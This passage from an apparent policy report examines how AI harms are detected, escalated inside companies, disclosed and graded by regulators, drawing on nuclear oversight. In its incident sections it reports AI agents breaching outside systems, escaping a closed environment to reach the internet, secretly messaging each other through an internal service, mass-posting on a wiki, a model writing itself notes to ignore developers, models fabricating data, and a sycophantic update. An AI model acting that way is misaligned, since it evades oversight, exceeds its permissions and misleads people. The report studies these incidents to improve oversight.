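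In a second experiment, the team used data on about 183,000 US mortgage applicants from 2019 and simulated which of those refused a loan would complain. The aim was to identify which of 115 groups, defined by combinations of race, sex and age, had financially healthy applicants refused unusually often. With β at 1.2, and financially healthier applicants more likely to complain, the betting test needed 638 reports on average to flag its first group. The flagged groups' true risk averaged 1.7 times the norm. With β at 1.8, the test needed more than 16,000 reports on average, so asking for stronger evidence of disparity can greatly delay the first flag.

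The simulation also included an unfavourable case in which financially weaker applicants complained most. The betting test still found groups at much higher risk. The quicker test did worse, and at one setting the groups it flagged had an average risk only 5 percent above the norm. This is a reason to prefer the betting test for AI when a flag would trigger an expensive step, such as a deep review.

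A chatbot developer could use the method for minors, for people who hold very long conversations, or for speakers of a particular language. It would need to know what share of its users each group makes up, which is difficult to estimate for minors because some lie about their age. The method also detects harm only when some groups are affected more than others. If an update makes a chatbot equally bad for everyone, no group will be over-represented, and the developer will need one of the tests for a rise in the total.

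Neither kind of test is possible if an organisation deals with reports one at a time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) notes that many reporting systems have no deliberate process for combining reports and seem to have achieved little beyond the individual cases.

### Detectors for rare conditions

A developer that hosts its model can also search conversations automatically instead of waiting for reports. This avoids the problem of users who don't complain, but it creates a new one when the condition is rare. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90 percent of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest. At OpenAI's estimated prevalence of 0.07 percent, a million users would produce these results:

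| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Users without signs | 9,993 | 989,307 | 999,300 |

The detector flags 10,623 people, and only about 6 percent of them show the signs. The flags are therefore a poor basis for action against individual users, and the number of flags is a poor trigger. If the true number of affected users doubled, the number of flags would rise by only about 6 percent. It would rise by more than 9 percent, with no change in anyone's health, if the false-positive rate rose from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, perhaps because users had started writing more horror fiction.

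A second check can make flags much more reliable. If another detector with the same accuracy examines only the flagged users, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, about 85 percent of those flagged twice will show the signs. The real figure would be lower, because two AI detectors are likely to make mistakes on the same conversations. Human reviewers could check a random sample of flags each week to see whether the detector itself had changed.

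OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Clinicians don't always agree either. When OpenAI asked them whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time.

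Sharma and colleagues also used two stages, with a smaller model to screen out irrelevant conversations and a larger one to rate the rest. The first stage kept almost 90 percent of the relevant conversations. In a test, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. The scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so this is a fairly loose standard, under which a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. It is good enough to show that severe cases are rare, but a trigger based on severe cases would need a stricter check.

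### Tolerances in finance

A statistical test can show that a rate has changed, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing tolerances from finance. Banks lose some money to fraud every month, so escalating every case would be useless. They compare losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to set "impact tolerances" for their important services, the points at which disruption becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers could manage without card payments for two hours but not for a day.

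Banks could do this only after agreeing on what to count. Basel II, a set of international banking rules, sorts operational losses into standard categories, such as internal fraud and external fraud. Without shared categories, one bank might record a loss as fraud and another might record the same kind of loss as a bookkeeping error, so a regulator could not compare their losses.

For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose agreeing on categories of harm, then monitoring them continuously, and only then setting tolerances. A company would have to report a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rate above a fixed limit for a particular harm. They argue that the useful trigger is an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, not the mere presence of harm.

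But a trigger that measures only change can miss a chatbot that was harmful from its first day, because its baseline is already harmful. It can also miss a gradual increase if the baseline moves with it. Suppose a company compares each quarter with the previous one and escalates at a 30 percent increase. A harm that grows by 5 percent a quarter would never trigger escalation, but after three years it would be 80 percent more common. This is a realistic worry because Anthropic reports that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the conversations users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. It can't tell whether the cause was its models, its users or the kind of conversation people chose to rate.

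The fixed limit is therefore essential. If the invented chatbot has 4 million weekly users, its usual 40 reports a week come to 10 per million. The company could escalate when the sequential test detects a 30 percent increase after an update, and also whenever the average over a quarter exceeds 15 per million, however slowly it rose. That limit is harder to justify than a bank's tolerance for fraud, because a bank can compare the money it loses with the cost of preventing the loss. The company has no similar way to calculate how many harmful conversations to accept in exchange for the benefits of a friendlier chatbot.

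### Why the data is not ready

Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as the number of users, which outsiders seldom have. If the chatbot's users had grown from 4 million to 7 million while its weekly reports rose from 40 to 70, the rate would have stayed at 10 per million, and user growth alone would explain the rise in reports. The developer would know this, but a regulator or hospital that saw only the reports would not. Gomez and colleagues point out that companies have so far published one-off research results, not continuous data.

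A rate also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's 0.07 percent for psychosis or mania is a share of weekly users, and the corresponding share of messages is 0.01 percent. The 0.076 percent that Sharma and colleagues found for distorted beliefs is a share of conversations. The 0.07 and 0.076 percent figures measure different things in different units, so their similarity does not mean that they confirm each other.

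Publicity affects the number of reports more than the number of people harmed. If a well-publicised lawsuit made people twice as likely to report a bad conversation, 40 reports a week would become 80 with no change in the chatbot. All the sequential tests above would raise an alarm, because they assume that reporting habits stay the same. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. That would limit the large number of poor-quality reports they worry about, but detecting slow, diffuse harm would then depend on voluntary reports, which are the most sensitive to news coverage.

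Random sampling of conversations partly avoids this problem, because publicity does not affect which conversations a company draws. The samples must be large. At a rate of 0.076 percent, 1.5 million conversations would contain about 1,140 severe cases, enough to detect a change of around 10 percent between samples of that size. A sample of 10,000 would contain seven or eight, so even a doubling could easily look like chance variation. Publicity can still change what people talk about, so a company would also need to track the mix of topics.

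Without agreed categories, even people who count the same thing get different answers. Three groups analysed what Grok was posting around the start of 2026:

- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classed 65 percent as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.
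- Oh put the sexualised share at 85 percent.

Only two of these three counts would have exceeded an absurdly high tolerance of 60 percent. The totals differ too. The Center estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, which averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the 6,700 an hour that Oh counted on a single day. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gives a figure of at least 1.8 million, but it covers only images of women.

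The Center's estimate for children shows how uncertain a total can be. The Center judged that 101 of the 20,000 images in its sample were likely to show sexualised children, and scaled this up to about 23,000 among the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes by the software that helped classify the images. For most purposes the exact figure doesn't matter, because any reasonable tolerance for such images is zero.

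Developers can still weaken a trigger because they choose their own baselines and definitions. A company that measures its normal rate of harm during a bad month gets a lenient trigger for years, and one that narrows its definition of "severe" can lower its rate immediately. An outside reviewer could reduce both risks by approving the baseline and definitions before a release and by running the old detector alongside any new one.

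### How regulators responded to the Grok images

X's assessments of its own risks illustrate the problem with baselines, because a trigger can't work for a system that the company has left out of its monitoring. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report described the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item".

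The signal was very strong. Even if X had accepted 79 such images an hour as normal, the sequential test for a doubled rate would have triggered at 118. The Decoder reports that the surge started on 31 December and that X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. The Center estimates that Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X first limited image editing to paying users and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the broader restriction to 14 January and says the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people.

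Regulators acted after the story became public. Britain's Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The European Commission followed on 26 January with a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the United States, the tool kept running with little government intervention, according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

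Both investigations have been slow. When Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content in October 2026, it had not yet issued a provisional finding. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects did not consent. The EU's case was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced its existing rules. She argues that X's duty under the Digital Services Act to assess the risks of its services already covered Grok.

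## How a warning moves up inside an AI company

The official investigations into Grok have lasted most of a year, but a company that hosts its own model can restrict it within minutes. What happens in the first days after a warning therefore depends mostly on whether the warning reaches someone at the company with the authority and willingness to act.

### Planning corrections in advance

The term "deployment correction" comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which adapts incident response in cybersecurity to AI models. The paper lists five kinds of correction, which the table applies to the invented chatbot.

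| Kind of correction | Possible use for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Restrict certain users | Keep minors on the old version |
| Limit how often people can use the model | Cap the number of messages per day |
| Restrict a capability or feature | Filter replies about suicide, or cap the length of conversations |
| Prohibit a use | Stop other companies from building therapy apps on the model |
| Shut the model down | Withdraw the update, or the whole chatbot |

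The process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. During preparation, before anything goes wrong, the company should set its triggers, build the tools for each correction and decide who may order it. It should also agree with business customers that it may restrict the model, and help them plan for an interruption.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company that raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes AI agents much more useful. Journalists then discover that people are using the agents to destabilise a small country's government. Agents are also stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security operations centre, which typically works around the clock, learns of this from the press. Its manager alerts the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The team already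 has a plan for such cases, so it quickly restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, then tells customers, government agencies and other developers. Several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards, the company lifts the limit.

The scenario is optimistic in that nobody at the company argues against the restriction. According to the same paper, someone might, because a correction can damage the company's reputation and revenue, expose it to lawsuits and send customers to a less careful competitor.

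### Who decides at three companies

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the early steps of the company's process. A warning can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator, the press or a review of activity on or off the platform. Staff follow an internal incident response plan to decide whether the event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its cause, and the company checks whether it has to report the incident to an authority.

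The framework gives no severity levels or internal deadlines and doesn't identify who may restrict a model. It also describes staff using information from the "investigation and remediation phase" to prepare an outside report, which could encourage them to finish investigating before they tell anyone.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers the most serious decisions about safeguards. An internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

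The table compares this with the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. Both predate the breakouts of 2026, so they may not reflect how the two companies would respond now.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
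| Who can overrule them | The board | Not clearly stated; the two inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors | Not clearly stated |
| After an incident | A response plan for triage, containment, investigation and reporting | Prepared procedures, including emergency limits on access, and practice exercises | Continuing review of safeguards after release |

Anthropic's policy was the most specific about withdrawal. If a released model needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide, even temporarily, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable model. But the trigger was a dangerous capability, such as substantial help with biological weapons. The three companies wrote these policies mainly for catastrophic risks, so a warning that a chatbot had become too agreeable might not reach the people named in the table. At OpenAI, such a warning would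 more likely go through the incident response plan, which has a broader scope.

In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assesses how well these frameworks cover decisions and oversight. The researchers scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

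The scores for governance, which covers decision-making and oversight, are the most relevant to escalation. The median was 20 percent, but a company that adopted the best practices found across the group would have scored 75 percent. That gap was the largest in the assessment and suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying one another. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who made final decisions or could veto them.

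These scores measure only published promises, so a company with a good unpublished procedure would score badly. The standard also came largely from SaferAI's own earlier work. Still, an outsider can hold a company only to what it has published. Vague wording may also be deliberate. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, and a promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to restrict a model within 24 hours.

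Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the team behind a framework still exists. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team remains.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest real case to the invented chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, published a week later, staff could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

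This was fast for an interim measure, because OpenAI had an old version ready and didn't wait to understand the cause. Only OpenAI could change the instructions or the model, so no outside body could have done the same.

But the first warning had come before the release, when some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The standard evaluations, however, had gone well, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so the testers' doubts had no score attached, and no rule required anyone to resolve them. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

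User approval was a particularly bad way to settle the disagreement, because people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI thought that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The research described earlier on Claude conversations similarly found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, build evaluations for sycophancy and let some users try updates early. The first change matters most for escalation because qualitative concerns could then trigger it. The change would be stronger if someone outside the product team had to sign off on the release when testers and metrics disagreed.

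### An account that OpenAI closed without calling the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the case as incident 1375. Gomez and colleagues discarded this school shooting from their test because AI was not a cause, but it is useful here as a case of internal escalation.

*OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged the suspect's conversations about gun violence and that the company banned the account in June 2025. Staff debated whether to contact Canadian police and decided not to. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the debate, some employees had urged the company's leaders to contact them. The warning therefore passed from software to human reviewers and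 then to people with the authority to act, but went no further.

OpenAI said it had seen no credible or imminent plan, so the activity had not met its criteria for a referral, which required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a description quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, the company said a small team trained on its usage policies makes such decisions. The team reviews the conversations of people who seem to be planning to hurt others and has the authority to act. OpenAI published that description about two months after it banned the account.

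The staff may have applied the threshold correctly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the harm was arguably not imminent in June. If so, the fault lies in the rule, which had no step between closing an account and calling the police. A team trained on usage policies is better placed to judge whether a conversation breaks the company's rules than whether someone not yet planning an attack is moving towards one. A specialist in threat assessment might have been able to judge that.

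After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had already made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user might never mention a target, a weapon or a date. It said it would have referred the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and said experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases. The ban had not fully worked, because the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the suspect's name.

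Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew of the suspect from earlier calls to the family's home. A lower threshold would also harm some people, since the police may visit someone who was writing a crime novel or venting. Al-Sibai describes considerable public anger that OpenAI was scanning conversations and reporting some of them at all. Planned killings are so rare that most flags would be false alarms, as with the mental health detectors discussed earlier. That is a reason to send more cases to a qualified reviewer but call the police about only some of them.

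### Delays in detecting, escalating and notifying

When a company takes months to report an incident, the delay may come from its monitoring, its internal decisions or its reluctance to talk to outsiders. Two cases from 2026 show why it helps to measure these causes separately.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the Anthropic model that sent the false homicide tip in July was running a test that involved interacting with randomly selected websites. It filled in a form on a public site for information about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the start of the message: "I may have information regarding this case". Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a filter classed the tip as spam before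 it reached detectives, so it did little damage.

In the other case, one of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. The company told the government in September, about a month after discovering the breach, so it must have discovered it around August.

| Incident | From event to detection | From detection to notification |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | About two months or more (July to late September) | Up to about two weeks (late September to early October) |
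| Breach of Australia's Medicare portal | About two months (June to around August) | About a month |

The period in the last column includes internal escalation, but neither company has given enough dates to separate that from the delay in notification. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's internal investigation took up at least part of the month.

The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of detection would have shortened the delay by at most about a week and a half. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have needed better monitoring, such as an automatic alert whenever a model in a test submits a form to a real website. For Medicare, the same 72-hour rule would have shortened the delay by nearly four weeks.

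A developer may also be the last to notice. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face itself detected the July intrusion into its systems and announced it about a week before OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. OpenAI had an earlier clue when one of its internal services, which the models were misusing to exchange messages, became unstable and stopped on 4 July. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day, more than two weeks before its public statement.

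### The 30-minute rule and the central halt system

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote a rule for what happens between an alert and a decision. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Simple detectors continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. These examine what the model has done and any reasoning they can see. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

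If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good trigger because the activity stops even if the teams disagree or can't tell whether something is wrong. But the monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of what is used to run the monitored models.

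An incident on 20 September tested the arrangement. An agent in a closed training environment gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job did not stop for about two and a half hours (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Lawmakers in the United States were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time (Stan, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

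Detection was quick, but the delay came afterwards. An agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the system classed the alert that way, the teams missed their 30-minute deadline by a wide margin. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models while it looked for the cause.

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central halt system called Control Room in two publications, *Managing frontier AI risk* and *Control Room*. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It cuts off the job at the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their program. If Control Room fails, model output also stops. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35 seconds come from the way servers temporarily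 store permission to run a job, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

Thirty-five seconds is impressive, but it doesn't include the time someone takes to decide to stop the job. On 20 September, Control Room would have helped much less if the staff had spent two hours deciding than if they had decided early and then struggled to stop the agent. OpenAI has since set jobs to stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so no one has to make the decision in that situation.

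Control Room covers research jobs. A product with hundreds of millions of users is harder to halt because a hospital or a business may be relying on it, so O'Brien and colleagues want fallback plans for customers and a list of exempt users prepared in advance. But the 30-minute rule could be adapted for released models. In the invented case, the company could decide beforehand that if the head of safety cannot explain a rise in self-harm reports within 24 hours, minors go back to the old version until someone can.

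The decision can also rest with the person using the model. OpenAI has described a monitor that pauses long-running internal sessions and alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alert looks false. This is quick, and false alarms cause little disruption. But the user probably wants the task finished, so the company should check a sample of the sessions that users chose to continue.

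### How OpenAI decides what to disclose

OpenAI's disclosure rules came after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported in September 2026 that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents were OpenAI's, and the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

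Less than two weeks later, the company published its procedure along with six reports of other incidents (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks:

- A case that is ready for disclosure becomes public within six business days.
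- A case that needs a minor investigation becomes public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation, typically a complex one involving other organisations, takes longer and has no fixed deadline.

OpenAI may publish a notice before it finishes investigating, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can go to senior leadership if someone overrules them. 日本時事新聞 adds that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about publication, and that OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm.

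Under these rules, the six reports disclosed incidents that probably did not meet any state's reporting threshold. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In others, models invented data or uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. The earliest incident occurred the previous October and became public about 11 months later. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases.

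The main weakness is that the third track has no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have gone there because it involved a foreign government. The affected organisation also needs to know sooner than the public, so a separate deadline for telling it would be more useful than a faster blog post. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding current laws would be more durable.

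### Speed and conflict of interest

A developer has good reasons to handle the first hours of an incident itself, because it has the logs and the old versions of the model and knows what it changed recently. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI finished restoring the old version before an outside panel could have obtained access. Requiring outside approval before a company could restrict its own model would only make people less safe.

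The conflict of interest matters most when the company decides to do nothing. Users, competitors and journalists can see a restriction and complain if it seems excessive. But when staff close a case or decide it doesn't meet a threshold, usually nobody outside the company finds out. The police-referral decision became public only because of a terrible crime, and the wiki episode only because outside researchers found the posts.

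OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on how strong the conflict is. The company paused valuable training and published reports that made its models look bad, which is hard to explain if commercial pressure alone determines its decisions. But it did so after the Hugging Face breach had brought the company intense public attention.

Employees can partly make up for a company's reluctance if they can raise concerns without going through their own managers. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns requires managers to promptly escalate issues they hear about, and OpenAI promises to protect people who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. AIWI, an initiative that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes that the policy has a separate path for AI safety concerns. That path involves subject experts, senior leadership and potentially the board's Safety and Security Committee, though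 it is unclear whether the experts are independent of the company.

SB 53 legally requires large developers to give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must send whoever made the report monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. A quarter is far too long to wait when a model is already harming people, so the quarterly sharing is more useful for checking how managers handle warnings than for raising urgent ones.

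Fairly junior staff should be able to impose a short, reversible restriction without permission, but overriding an unresolved warning should require someone more senior to put their name and reasons on record. The company should also log every serious case that it decides not to escalate, and let an outsider read a random sample. OpenAI has begun to admit such outsiders as embedded assessors, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In the police-referral case, a log like this would have shown eight months before the shooting that staff disagreed about a user who talked about gun violence, while there was still time to question the threshold.

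## Graded intervention by regulators

A log of closed cases is useful only if someone who reads it can act on it. Regulators in other industries can order an inspection, attach conditions to a product or ban it, and some tie each step to the seriousness of the evidence. The smaller steps matter because a regulator that can only ban products will tend to act late, since banning a popular product on early evidence is hard to defend.

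### How the US nuclear regulator grades its response

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a graded system, the reactor oversight process, since 2000. It bases two inspectors at each nuclear plant and also sends specialist teams. When inspectors find that an operator has fallen short, they usually estimate how much the failure increased the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. The size of the increase determines the colour assigned to the finding.

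| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low to moderate | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Substantial | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a backup pump fails and the core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 per year until the pump is repaired. If the repair takes 30 days, the increase averaged over a year is about 8 in a million, and the finding is White. If it takes 60 days, the increase is about 16 in a million, and the finding is Yellow. The colour depends on both what broke and how long it stayed broken, and regulators can assign it without waiting for an accident.

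Operators also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and these get colours too. The NRC wants a crossed threshold to mean about the same thing and lead to a similar range of actions, whether it comes from an indicator or an inspection.

The agency combines all these inputs in a table called the action matrix. The version below is from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, a manual chapter issued in October 2024. A "cornerstone" is one of seven areas that the NRC monitors, such as emergency preparedness. It counts as degraded if it has three White inputs or one Yellow input.

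| Column | What puts a plant there | NRC response | Who meets the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All inputs are Green | Routine inspection | Nobody |
| 2 | One or two White inputs in the same broad area | First level of extra inspection | A branch chief or division director |
| 3 | One degraded cornerstone, or three White inputs in the same broad area | Second level | The regional administrator |
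| 4 | One Red input, several Yellow inputs, several degraded cornerstones, or one that stays degraded for more than five quarters alongside a further White input | Third level, and possibly an order | The NRC's top staff official |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Shutdown order | The top staff official and the commissioners |

At the first level of extra inspection, the operator works out what caused the problem. Inspectors review that analysis and check that the fixes are, in the NRC's words, "prompt and effective". The second level, described in the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021), also covers causes shared by several problems, and inspectors assess for themselves how far those problems extend. At the third level, inspectors examine the breadth and depth of the plant's failings and its safety culture, which includes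 whether employees feel free to raise concerns. They must also determine whether the NRC itself responded properly to the plant's earlier decline.

A plant cannot operate in Column 5. The NRC can also order a shutdown in Column 4, without waiting for its inspectors to finish.

One strength of the matrix is that moderate problems add up, unlike in the severity scale of Gomez and colleagues. Three White inputs in one cornerstone have the same effect as one Yellow. The matrix also limits officials' discretion, because the agency's top staff official has to approve any response gentler or harsher than the column allows and inform the commissioners.

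Disputing a finding's colour doesn't change when the finding starts to count. If inspectors tell an operator about a potentially White finding in the second quarter and the NRC confirms it in the third, it counts from the start of the second quarter.

### The 2026 cuts to nuclear inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC voted to streamline its Reactor Oversight Process. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, this vote, savings made in 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections will together cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The agency argues that plants have become safer since 2000 and that some inspections took many hours and found very little. It was also following an executive order, described in an NRC staff paper, to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks.

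The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners voted against parts of an earlier set of staff recommendations. In its summary, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the NRC to rewrite its inspection procedures and notes that the agency is moving resources from oversight to licensing.

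The NRC also expects to document fewer findings of very low significance (Green). These findings don't move a plant out of Column 1, but under the 2024 manual the NRC also uses them to detect patterns. If six findings in a year point to the same weakness in how people work or how the plant fixes its problems, the NRC records a "theme" and follows up if it persists. With fewer findings on record, a plant could have the same weakness and never reach six. An AI regulator that stopped recording near misses to save time would have the same problem.

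### Grading AI incidents without a risk model

Engineers can calculate a reactor's core damage frequency by listing its pumps and valves, estimating how often each one fails and working out which combinations of failures would damage the core. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a general-purpose AI model with hundreds of millions of users.

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, discuss three kinds of threshold that policymakers and companies use. Computing thresholds are common in policy but have significant limitations, companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds, and risk thresholds are gaining support. Computing and capability thresholds are of little use for grading incidents, because a model can start hurting people without crossing either. Newman and colleagues also recommend adding a margin of safety to any threshold and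 including outsiders in setting it. Both would be sensible for incident grades too.

For emergency preparedness, radiation protection and security, NRC inspectors mostly use decision charts based on which protection failed and how badly, rather than core damage frequency. That measure wouldn't reflect the danger of a broken evacuation siren, which makes a core accident no more likely but could make one much deadlier. An AI regulator could start with similar charts and grade an incident by how much protection was left.

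| Colour | What happened | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | One safeguard failed and others held | A filter misses a dangerous request, but the model refuses it | The company fixes and records the fault |
| White | Only one safeguard was left | An agent gets past its sandbox and a firewall stops it | The regulator checks the company's explanation and its fix |
| Yellow | No safeguard held, but the harm was limited | An agent enters another organisation's network | The regulator runs its own tests and restricts the affected use |
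| Red | The harm was severe or irreversible, or the operator could not stop the system | An agent shuts down a hospital's computers | The regulator orders a deep review and halts the system |

The Hugging Face breach would be at least Yellow under this table. As in the nuclear matrix, three White incidents with a related cause could count as one Yellow. For harm that does not come from a single event, the regulator could assign colours by how far the rate of harm exceeds a tolerance.

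Counting safeguards is much cruder than using a reactor risk model, because it treats all safeguards as equally strong and assumes they fail independently. But a model and the AI monitor checking it may have the same weakness. A regulator would have to adjust the table as it learned which safeguards tend to fail together.

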